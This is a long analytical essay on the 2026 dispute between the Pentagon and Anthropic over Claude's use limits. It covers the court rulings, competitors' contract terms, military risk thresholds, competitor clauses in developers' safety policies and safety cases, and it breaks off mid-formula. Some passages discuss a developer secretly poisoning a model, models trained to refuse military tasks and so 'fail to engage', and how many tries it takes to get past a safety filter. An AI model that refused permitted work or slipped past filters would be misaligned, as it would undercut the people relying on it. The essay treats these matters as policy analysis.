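Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

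Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

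On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Both let officials exclude a supplier whose products endanger government computer systems, but they define the danger differently. The next day Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

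Anthropic sued in two courts, because Congress sends challenges under § 4713 straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March while she considered the case. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the judges thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military supply during a war. Defence contractors therefore couldn't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but could use it elsewhere.

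The Pentagon continued removing Anthropic's products during the lawsuits. The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label* reports that a government lawyer said in July that the Pentagon planned to finish by 30 September. By early October the Pentagon had said that it no longer used Anthropic's products, even in the Maven Smart System. Lin's orders allowed this because they never required the Pentagon to buy Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help officials switch to another supplier. The lawsuits were therefore about whether the government may do more to a developer than stop buying from it.

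### Elected officials or the vendor

The government's best argument rests on democratic control of the armed forces. Voters elect a president, who answers to them, to Congress and to the courts for how the military fights, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

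Developers' limits also pose a practical problem, because an army buys from many suppliers. If each could write its own rules, an officer planning an operation would have to know what every component's maker had forbidden. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions, but this requirement alone would be a serious problem during an attack, since a commander with a swarm of drones a few minutes away can't wait for a vendor's approval.

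Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions. His argument about weapons was that Claude couldn't yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. In a January email, he wrote that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer can say what its product can't do reliably without claiming authority over military decisions.

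He argued that surveillance law lags behind what AI makes possible, as in his example of recorded public conversations. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

One of these two limits could be justified without the other. The Pentagon can run its own tests of whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon, and if Claude passed, Anthropic's objection to that use would be much weaker. Until then, officials do little to answer the objection by pointing out that the use is lawful, because a lawful use can still be beyond what the model can do.

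No test can settle the surveillance question. Congress should answer it, and Anthropic is a poor substitute. But the argument from democracy is weaker for surveillance than for weapons. It relies on voters to control the government, but mass surveillance would give the government more power over voters, many of whom would never learn that officials were watching them.

Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over operations. A company that declines to sell for one purpose doesn't have a veto if the buyer can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. The word fits better when the buyer already depends on the product. Anthropic was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, so in February the Pentagon couldn't replace Claude immediately.

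### The California ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her decision covered the § 3252 designation, Hegseth's order to contractors and the agencies' compliance with Trump's ban.

A company that alleges retaliation for its speech has to show that the Constitution protects the speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin held that Anthropic's public argument about the limits of military AI was protected, and the government didn't dispute that its measures would deter people from speaking.

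She relied largely on the government's own words to establish the motive. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo of 2 March, in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations, partly because Anthropic had engaged in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in force for about two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded them as a supply chain risk.

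The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract without public comment. But its lawyers also told the court that the government feared tampering regardless of the contract's terms. Lin concluded that signing alone wouldn't have spared Anthropic the measures, which made it hard to believe that its refusal to sign had caused them.

The government also has to warn a domestic company and hear its reply before imposing such a label, unless the matter is urgent. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it had sued. A hearing might have made a difference, because Michael's memo contained a basic mistake about the technology. He feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that

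- a deployed model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't reach it or shut it down;
- Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do;
- the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it.

The government's lawyers then dropped the claim about remote control and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a later version.

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as describing covert acts, which excludes a company that openly insists on a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never explained which milder measures he had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law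 authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

Lin thought the official reasons were a pretext. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. This is weaker evidence than she suggested, because the designation and the threat to use the Act were both ways to avoid working under Anthropic's limits, and a government can need a product while distrusting its maker. Michael's email of 4 March is harder to reconcile with the official reasons. He had described Anthropic as a hostile party two days earlier, and a buyer who really feared sabotage would be unlikely to accept better contract wording as a solution. In April, White House officials also discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

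Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points, rejecting its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruling for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under § 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

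The majority began with the definition in Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation to disrupt or manipulate what it does. Anthropic argued that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the whole list to people with bad motives. The majority disagreed, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains, holding that "manipulate" doesn't always imply bad intent and that what matters is how a supplier changes a product's function, whatever its reasons. The definition also lacks "adversary", a word that had helped Anthropic in California.

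The majority then applied this reading to training. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles, which it calls a constitution, and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping make biological weapons. On the majority's reading, a developer manipulates a model's design and operation by training it to refuse tasks, even if the developer does so openly and for good reasons.

The judges then considered whether the Pentagon had enough evidence of a risk. They noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could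 therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

Anthropic's constitutional claims failed too. The majority found that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Section 4713 also lets officials delay notice when national security is urgently at stake. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

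Lin had taken a milder view of the same kind of evidence. In the record before her, the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection.

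But the majority had noticed that a company that can't reach a model after delivery can still train a restriction into it beforehand. Anthropic's evidence about remote access doesn't address this. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model, which is a good reply if the tests would find the restriction, but they might not. A refusal that occurs only in a rare battlefield situation is as easy to miss as the rare advice to attack in the war games.

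Both rulings can be right about the statutes, because Congress worded them differently. The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing a narrower measure than the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But the judges disagreed about whether Hegseth was punishing a critic, as Lin thought, or excluding a supplier that had rejected his terms, as the majority thought.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

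Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress passed § 4713 to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

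Her worry seems justified. Many products restrict what their users can do. For example, the maker of a program that refuses to open an unverified file has decided how the program should function. The majority's reading would still require officials to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. This requirement is a weak protection if judges readily accept the findings.

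On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, that Hegseth bypassed the law's protections for suppliers, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation. Anthropic also warns that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026).

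*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. This is hard to accept, since other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the September ruling may not last.

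### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The agreement let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it also opposed mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but it tied the limit on weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy. It said it would enforce its limits by running the models in the cloud, with its own safeguards and with security-cleared employees involved.

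Critics objected that this left surveillance to the same laws Amodei considered out of date. A few days later, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement to bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. Covering purchased data addresses an important gap, because a government may be able to buy data that it would need a warrant to collect. But because the amendment bars only intentional surveillance, it doesn't cover the accident Anthropic had warned about, in which the model collects more than its user meant it to.

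In a memo to his staff, which Lin's order quotes from a press report, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion needs checking, but outsiders can't inspect what happens on a classified network.

The table sets OpenAI's terms beside those that Anthropic wanted and those that Google accepted in April.

| Developer | Limit on use | How the limit would be enforced |
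|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | A contract claim, if Anthropic learned of a breach; it can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude |
| OpenAI (as amended) | Any lawful use, except intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; law and Pentagon policy govern autonomous weapons | The contract, OpenAI's software safeguards and its cleared employees |
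| Google | Any lawful use | Mainly the government's own lawyers and overseers, since Google has no veto over lawful decisions |

The Pentagon accepted a supplier that says it keeps technical safeguards running and rejected one whose two limits were only contract terms. This is a strange choice if officials were worried mainly about a model that stops working in battle, because software filters, unlike contract clauses, can block a request. Officials may have trusted OpenAI to block only what was already unlawful. Or they may have minded Anthropic's claim to a say in how its model was used, and its public defence of that claim, more than the risk of a refusal.

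### When a refusal is a safeguard

Anthropic regards a model's refusal to do something dangerous as a safeguard, while a refusal in a defence system looks like a failure to perform to the D.C. Circuit majority, and the same refusal can be both.

Suppose an air-defence system uses a model to decide whether to fire at approaching objects. Of every 1,000 objects, 990 are missiles and ten are airliners. One version of the model always fires. A more cautious version does not fire at eight of the ten airliners, but it also does not fire at 20 of the missiles. The developer can truthfully report that the cautious version averted eight disasters, and the army can truthfully report that it failed to engage 20 missiles. If each airliner carries 100 people and each missile that gets through kills three, the cautious version saves 800 people but allows missiles to kill 60. If each missile kills 50 people,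 it still saves 800 but allows missiles to kill 1,000.

The army is therefore right that a refusal can cause deaths, and the developer is right that obedience can too. They could settle a case like this by measuring both kinds of error and asking how quickly a person could take over when the model refuses. If there is an hour to spare, a refusal does little harm because an officer can look at the radar and decide.

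A delay is usually less harmful in surveillance than in the use of weapons. If a model declines to compile a list of people who attended a protest, an analyst can take the request to a supervisor or a judge. But once officials have read a wrongly compiled list, the disclosure cannot be undone. The fear that a system might "fail to engage" is therefore a serious objection to restrictions on weapons, but a poor reason to exclude a company for its limit on domestic surveillance.

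It also matters whether the user knows about the restriction in advance. Many cranes have a device that stops them from lifting more than their rated load. The crew regard it as a safeguard because the limit is written in the cab and they can plan around it. They would consider the crane faulty if it stopped for reasons only the manufacturer knew.

By this standard, the government has a fair complaint about training. Anthropic teaches Claude broad principles as well as specific prohibitions, and nobody can list in advance every request that a model will refuse because of such principles. An army that buys such a model needs to test its refusals as carefully as its answers, and needs a way to work around mistaken refusals without contacting the developer.

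The complaint is much weaker against a limit in a contract, which an officer can read before an operation and which can't stop a weapon from firing. But the majority treated Anthropic's contractual limits as a reason to fear what it might train into Claude. If that reasoning survives, a developer that states its limits is more likely to be excluded than one that keeps quiet. Officers would then know less about what their models might refuse to do.

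## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

No legislature has decided how often a military AI system may fail. The judges in Anthropic's two lawsuits didn't have to decide that either, because those cases were about whether officials could exclude a supplier. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies have set their own standards instead, and that talk of a race with China has helped them do it.

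### The limits Starr proposed

Khlaaf and West contrast these companies with Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr thought President Truman was right to use atomic bombs against Japan, and he developed his methods during a real arms race. He still held that judging a risk means considering the public's values as well as the engineering.

The table gives figures for his upper bound and design target for nuclear power. The last column shows what each would mean if all 340 million Americans faced the full risk.

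| Limit | Chance of death per person per year | Deaths per million people per year | Deaths per year in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 100 | 34,000 |
| Design target | 10⁻⁸ (1 in 100 million) | 0.01 | 3 or 4 |

Khlaaf and West's quotation from Starr gives the design target as both 10⁻⁸, which is 0.01 deaths per million, and 0.1 deaths per million. The 0.1 is probably a misprint for 0.01, because Starr sets the target at one-hundredth of the risk from natural hazards. Floods, storms, lightning and similar hazards kill a few hundred Americans in a typical year, or one or two per million, and one-hundredth of that is close to 10⁻⁸.

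The upper bound is less strict than it sounds, since it would allow nearly as many deaths as American road accidents cause. Khlaaf and West cite the usual principle that engineers who meet the bound should still reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

### Whose losses count

Starr also considered how to add up harm to different people. If the first day an accident disables someone counts as one point of harm to society, the second day as two points, and so on, then disabling one person for a year counts as 66,795 points, while disabling 365 people for a day each counts as 365. Starr called this an individual value system. On a societal scale, harm is proportional to the total days of disability, so the two cases are equal. A model that saves 10,000 travellers an hour each but puts one innocent person in prison may therefore rate very well on the societal scale but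 very badly on the individual one.

Starr thought autocracies and military organisations relied too heavily on the societal scale, while democracies used both scales. He also thought an expert's job in a democracy ends once she has measured the risk. Khlaaf and West conclude that companies that choose their own risk thresholds act like experts in an autocracy, even as they promise to help democracies keep the lead.

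Engineers now use "societal risk" to mean the chance of a single event that kills many people. Anyone who worries about such events will be more cautious about AI. Suppose 1,000 officers each make a mistake that kills one person on one day in 100, so that about ten people die each day. If one model advises all the officers and fails on one day in 100, nobody may die for months, and then 1,000 people may die in a day. The average is the same, but most people would consider the second case worse. This supports Khlaaf and West's view that matching the average human is not an adequate standard for a military system, though their own reason is that AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human error.

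Developers' risk thresholds mostly concern disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets no maximum probability for such harm; OpenAI promises only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI has other safeguards for smaller harms, but an army can't use this definition to decide how many mistaken strikes on family homes to accept.

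### Did talk of a race lower the standards?

Khlaaf and West think it did. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who said the AI future would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety". They answer that safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable. They also criticise Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to develop evaluations for general-purpose models. The task force tested general capabilities instead of using established military safety procedures, and its work ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

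This is evidence that officials preferred speed, but not that they had a strict threshold for AI and lowered it. Khlaaf and West say that nobody had set one. Their claim is more convincing if it means that AI isn't held to standards that other military equipment has to meet. One is MIL-STD-882, which calls for engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest, and defines thresholds for acceptable risk.

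Hegseth's memorandum, which came after their paper, is better evidence of weak standards than anything they had, because it allows a board to waive requirements and directs officials to weigh risks as if at war. It gives less support to their complaint that technologists take decisions away from the public, because Hegseth serves an elected president.

### Borrowed words

Khlaaf and West also accuse developers of using safety engineering terms in weaker senses. A traditional safety case shows that a system meets a limit already set. Google DeepMind, however, wrote of a "robustness target set based on a safety case", which Khlaaf and West take to mean that the limit comes from the developer's own argument. They also object when developers promise to show that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but don't define the phrase or give a probability.

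The criticism about targets is partly unfair. An engineer who knows the risk limit for a whole aircraft may use its safety case to work out how reliable each valve must be, so some targets come from the safety case. But the overall limit has to come from elsewhere, and AI developers have no public limit to start from.

In computer security, a red team stages an attack on an organisation to test whether its staff notice and respond. In AI, red-teaming usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model so that the developer can improve its safeguards. Khlaaf and West think boundary testing or stress testing would be a better name for this. The difference in usage doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead, but a procurement officer who reads that a model has passed red-teaming may believe that somebody attacked a network like hers with the model running on it, when the testers only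 typed questions. She can avoid this mistake by asking what the testers attacked and who had to respond.

### A function that needs level 2

Khlaaf and West give safety integrity levels as an example of thresholds engineers can check. Each level limits how often a safety function may fail when needed.

| Level | Share of demands on which the function may fail | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
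| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose people step in front of an army's self-driving trucks 40 times a year, and the trucks must stop each time. Without the stopping function, there would be 40 collisions a year. If the army will tolerate one collision every five years, the function has to reduce the number by a factor of 200, so it may fail on at most 0.5 per cent of demands, which is within level 2.

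The army still has to specify the exact figure, because a function at the weak end of level 2 would allow a collision every two and a half years, while one at the strong end would allow a collision every 25 years. Testers would need about 600 representative demands in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the function meets the 0.5 per cent limit.

Khlaaf and West warn that errors accumulate when one AI system's output feeds another. If stopping the truck depended on three models in sequence, each failing independently on 0.5 per cent of demands, the whole function would fail on about 1.5 per cent and drop to level 1. The cautious air-defence model in the earlier example fires at two airliners in ten, a failure rate of 20 per cent, which is too high even for level 1.

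### Where the older methods fall short

These calculations are possible because the trucks' function does only one job. A model on GenAI.mil may draft a letter, summarise a regulation and write code within an hour, and its failure rate will depend on the mix of tasks. Khlaaf and West reply that engineers should assess particular applications, just as aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. This is a good answer for an army, because an army ought to know what it wants a model to do.

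It helps less when a developer has to decide whether to release a model that strangers will use in ways the developer can't foresee. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic no longer lists the controls that future models will need and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. The company admits that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

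Safety engineers have traditionally worried about systems that fail, but a model can also do harm by working well, for example by giving a terrorist correct instructions for making a pathogen. Developers use capability tests to look for this danger. OpenAI, for instance, tests whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Khlaaf and West answer that misuse is an old problem and that such tests don't establish that a military system is safe. They are right about the tests. A model that can't design a virus may still mistake a school for a barracks, so an army needs to test for both misuse and failure.

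Failure rates are also a poor measure of protection against misuse, because attackers choose the demands placed on the safeguard. A filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts would barely qualify for level 2, but an attacker who tries 100 independent variations has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

Officers could add that armies already accept risks that civil regulators would refuse. If Starr's design target applied to the Pentagon's workforce of 3.5 million, it would allow AI to kill one person about every 29 years. No army at war could promise so few deaths, and it may be right to use an unreliable system if soldiers would be in more danger without it. But soldiers serve under commanders who may order them into danger, while people who live near a target haven't agreed to the risk. A looser limit for soldiers therefore doesn't justify a looser one for civilians.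 Nor does it justify having no limit, as MIL-STD-882 shows.

### When competitors drop their safeguards

Developers' own limits can depend on how other developers behave. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists conditions for halting deployment in nine of 12 companies' policies and for halting development in eight, with Anthropic's included in both counts. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

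Anthropic gave up that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, explains that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

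Its remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
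| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | To delay until it at least matches their protection |
| A competitor has weak safeguards and is level or close behind | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

People who talk about a race expect the situation in the last row. Even in the first row, a long delay could use up the lead that made the delay compulsory. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but outsiders can't hold the company to a pause that is optional.

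When it announced its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

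In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical, so the competitor clause was probably still in force.

OpenAI's conduct that summer was more cautious than the clause might suggest. It paused some training for two weeks and kept many Astra projects on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A careless competitor can avoid that overhead, which creates the kind of pressure the clause provides for.

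Google DeepMind's framework defines capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". In the February 2025 version, the company presented its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause, which applies only after a competitor has released a high-risk system.

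### How small additions become a large risk

These clauses give developers a reason to consider marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other models already pose. This reasoning can be sound, and Anthropic used it when it objected to the suspension of Fable 5.

Trouble starts when many developers reason this way. If each new release raises the total risk by a fraction g, then after n releases

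**total risk = starting risk × (1 + g)ⁿ**

If every developer accepts a 10 per cent increase in risk, total risk more than doubles after eight releases, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little.

Some developers judge a model against a fixed baseline, so it can't pass merely because similar models are already on sale. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI.

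But the competitor clauses let the point of comparison shift again when a developer chooses its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 80 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 85 per cent and still be more protective. If the rival then dropped to 60 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 65. Each time, OpenAI would have to find that the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, but each in a series of small increases could pass that test.

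Anthropic has some protection against this. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, must approve the risk report. But the board and the Trust can restrain only Anthropic, and nobody is responsible for the total risk. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the relevant developers.

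### Military exemptions and the oversight that remains

Governments could decide how much risk is acceptable, but many of their rules do not cover military use. The table compares the European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, the White House budget office's April 2025 guidance to federal agencies (M-25-21), and California's frontier AI law (SB 53).

| Rule | What it leaves out | What it still covers |
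|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them | Systems that also have civilian or police uses |
| Council of Europe convention | National defence; states also need not apply it when protecting their national security interests | Other public uses; security work must still respect international law and democratic institutions |
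| US guidance M-25-21 | AI in national security systems | Tests, impact assessments and human oversight for other high-impact federal uses |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from lawful federal activity | Large developers' duty to publish and follow a safety framework |

The EU Act exempts only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so it still applies to a police force that uses the same system as an army. To qualify for the exemption, the border agency in the earlier example would have to show that its cameras served only national security, which would be hard if officers also used them to find farm workers.

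Public rules can also apply to a model before the military gets it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company manages catastrophic risks in order to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. But a developer may give the military a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and these rules don't determine how officers use it.

The law of war still applies to the officers. Parties to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons, and the United States, which hasn't joined it, reviews weapons under its own policy. Software that ranks targets may not get such a review if officials classify it as decision support. In the United States, NSPM-11 requires reliable and controllable systems, the Pentagon has a directive on autonomous weapons, and Congress, auditors and courts can examine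 what officials do. These bodies often can't see classified evidence or get involved only after the harm has occurred, and none of them has set a tolerable failure rate.

Civilian oversight isn't a ready-made substitute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI, excluding military uses. It found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

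The good reasons for keeping war plans from a civilian regulator don't require secrecy about how much risk a country accepts. A legislature could decide how many mistaken strikes per thousand would make the army withdraw a targeting tool. It could publish that number while the test results stayed secret, and an enemy would learn little from it.

Khlaaf and West want legislators, judges and civil society to deliberate on such limits. They accept that this may take years or decades. An army that can't wait that long could ask a legislature for a temporary limit on one tool.

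### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

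The accord may change little at Anthropic, whose policy already provides for board involvement, outside review of some risk reports and a roughly annual check on whether the company follows its own procedures. It could matter more at a company with weaker arrangements. But an auditor can only check a company's conduct against a standard, and the accord lets each company set its own. If a company relaxes its safeguards under a competitor clause, the auditor may confirm that the company followed the clause.

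Audits could still make the competitor clauses work better. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' protection only if it has strong evidence that all of them can make a good case for safety. At present, it would have to rely largely on what they choose to publish. Credible audits of the other signatories would supply some of that evidence, but they wouldn't cover Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek. A developer that counted Chinese companies as competitors could therefore still say the condition hadn't been met.

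## How each view of security changes the safety case

A developer or an army has to state its standard in writing when it makes a safety case. People who disagree about whose security is at stake can therefore write different cases for the same system, even when they accept the same test results.

Suppose an army's analysts study satellite pictures and label sites as military or civilian for the officers who plan operations. Working by hand, they label 4,000 sites a month and get 2 per cent wrong, which is 80. Reviewers check every label and catch 90 per cent of the mistakes, so eight wrong labels a month reach the planners. The army wants a frontier model to flag and label the sites first. The analysts could then cover 10,000 sites a month with 1 per cent wrong, which is 100. If the reviewers still catch 90 per cent, ten wrong labels a month would reach the planners.

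The share of wrong labels the planners receive falls by half, from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, but the number rises from eight to ten a month. The intelligence branch can truthfully write that each label is half as likely to be wrong, and the army's adviser on civilian harm can also truthfully write that the model adds two mistakes a month, either of which could be a school marked as a barracks.

### From the top claim to the evidence

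Either of them would begin with a top claim, which has to state the setting because a safety case covers deployment only "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Here the claim might be that the model is acceptably safe for labelling sites in daytime pictures of one region, provided a reviewer checks each label before a planner sees it.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires that the claim also be about an outcome, because a developer can follow every standard and run the best available tests on a system that is still too dangerous.

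Nobody can test such a broad claim directly, so the writer breaks it into sub-claims. The intelligence branch might argue that

- the model gets at most 1 per cent of labels wrong;
- reviewers catch at least 90 per cent of its mistakes;
- planners don't use the labels for anything outside the stated context.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this step decomposition. It depends on the list leaving out nothing important, which the writer should state and defend as a separate claim. They also describe substitution, which means replacing a claim that is hard to test with a similar one that is easier to test. Nobody can test the model on next month's pictures, but the army can test it on 5,000 past sites whose true use the army knows. The writer must then argue that the past sites resemble the future ones.

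The test results are the evidence. If the model mislabels 50 of the 5,000 sites, its true error rate is probably between about 0.7 and 1.3 per cent. If it labels 10,000 sites a month and reviewers catch 90 per cent of its mistakes, seven to 13 wrong labels would get through each month. A test of this size therefore can't establish whether more mistakes would get through than the current eight.

A good case also includes defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, along with what the writer has done about each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds:

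| Kind of defeater | What it challenges | Example for the site-flagging model |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | In a trial month, 3 per cent of the model's labels were wrong |
| Undermining | The evidence | The answers for the 5,000 test sites came from an old database that the model also learned from, so both may contain the same mistakes |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | Reviewers did catch 90 per cent of mistakes, but those were mistakes by human analysts, and the model's may be harder to spot |

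The undercutting defeater is the most serious of these examples. The number of mistakes that get through is

**sites labelled × share wrong × share of mistakes that reviewers miss**

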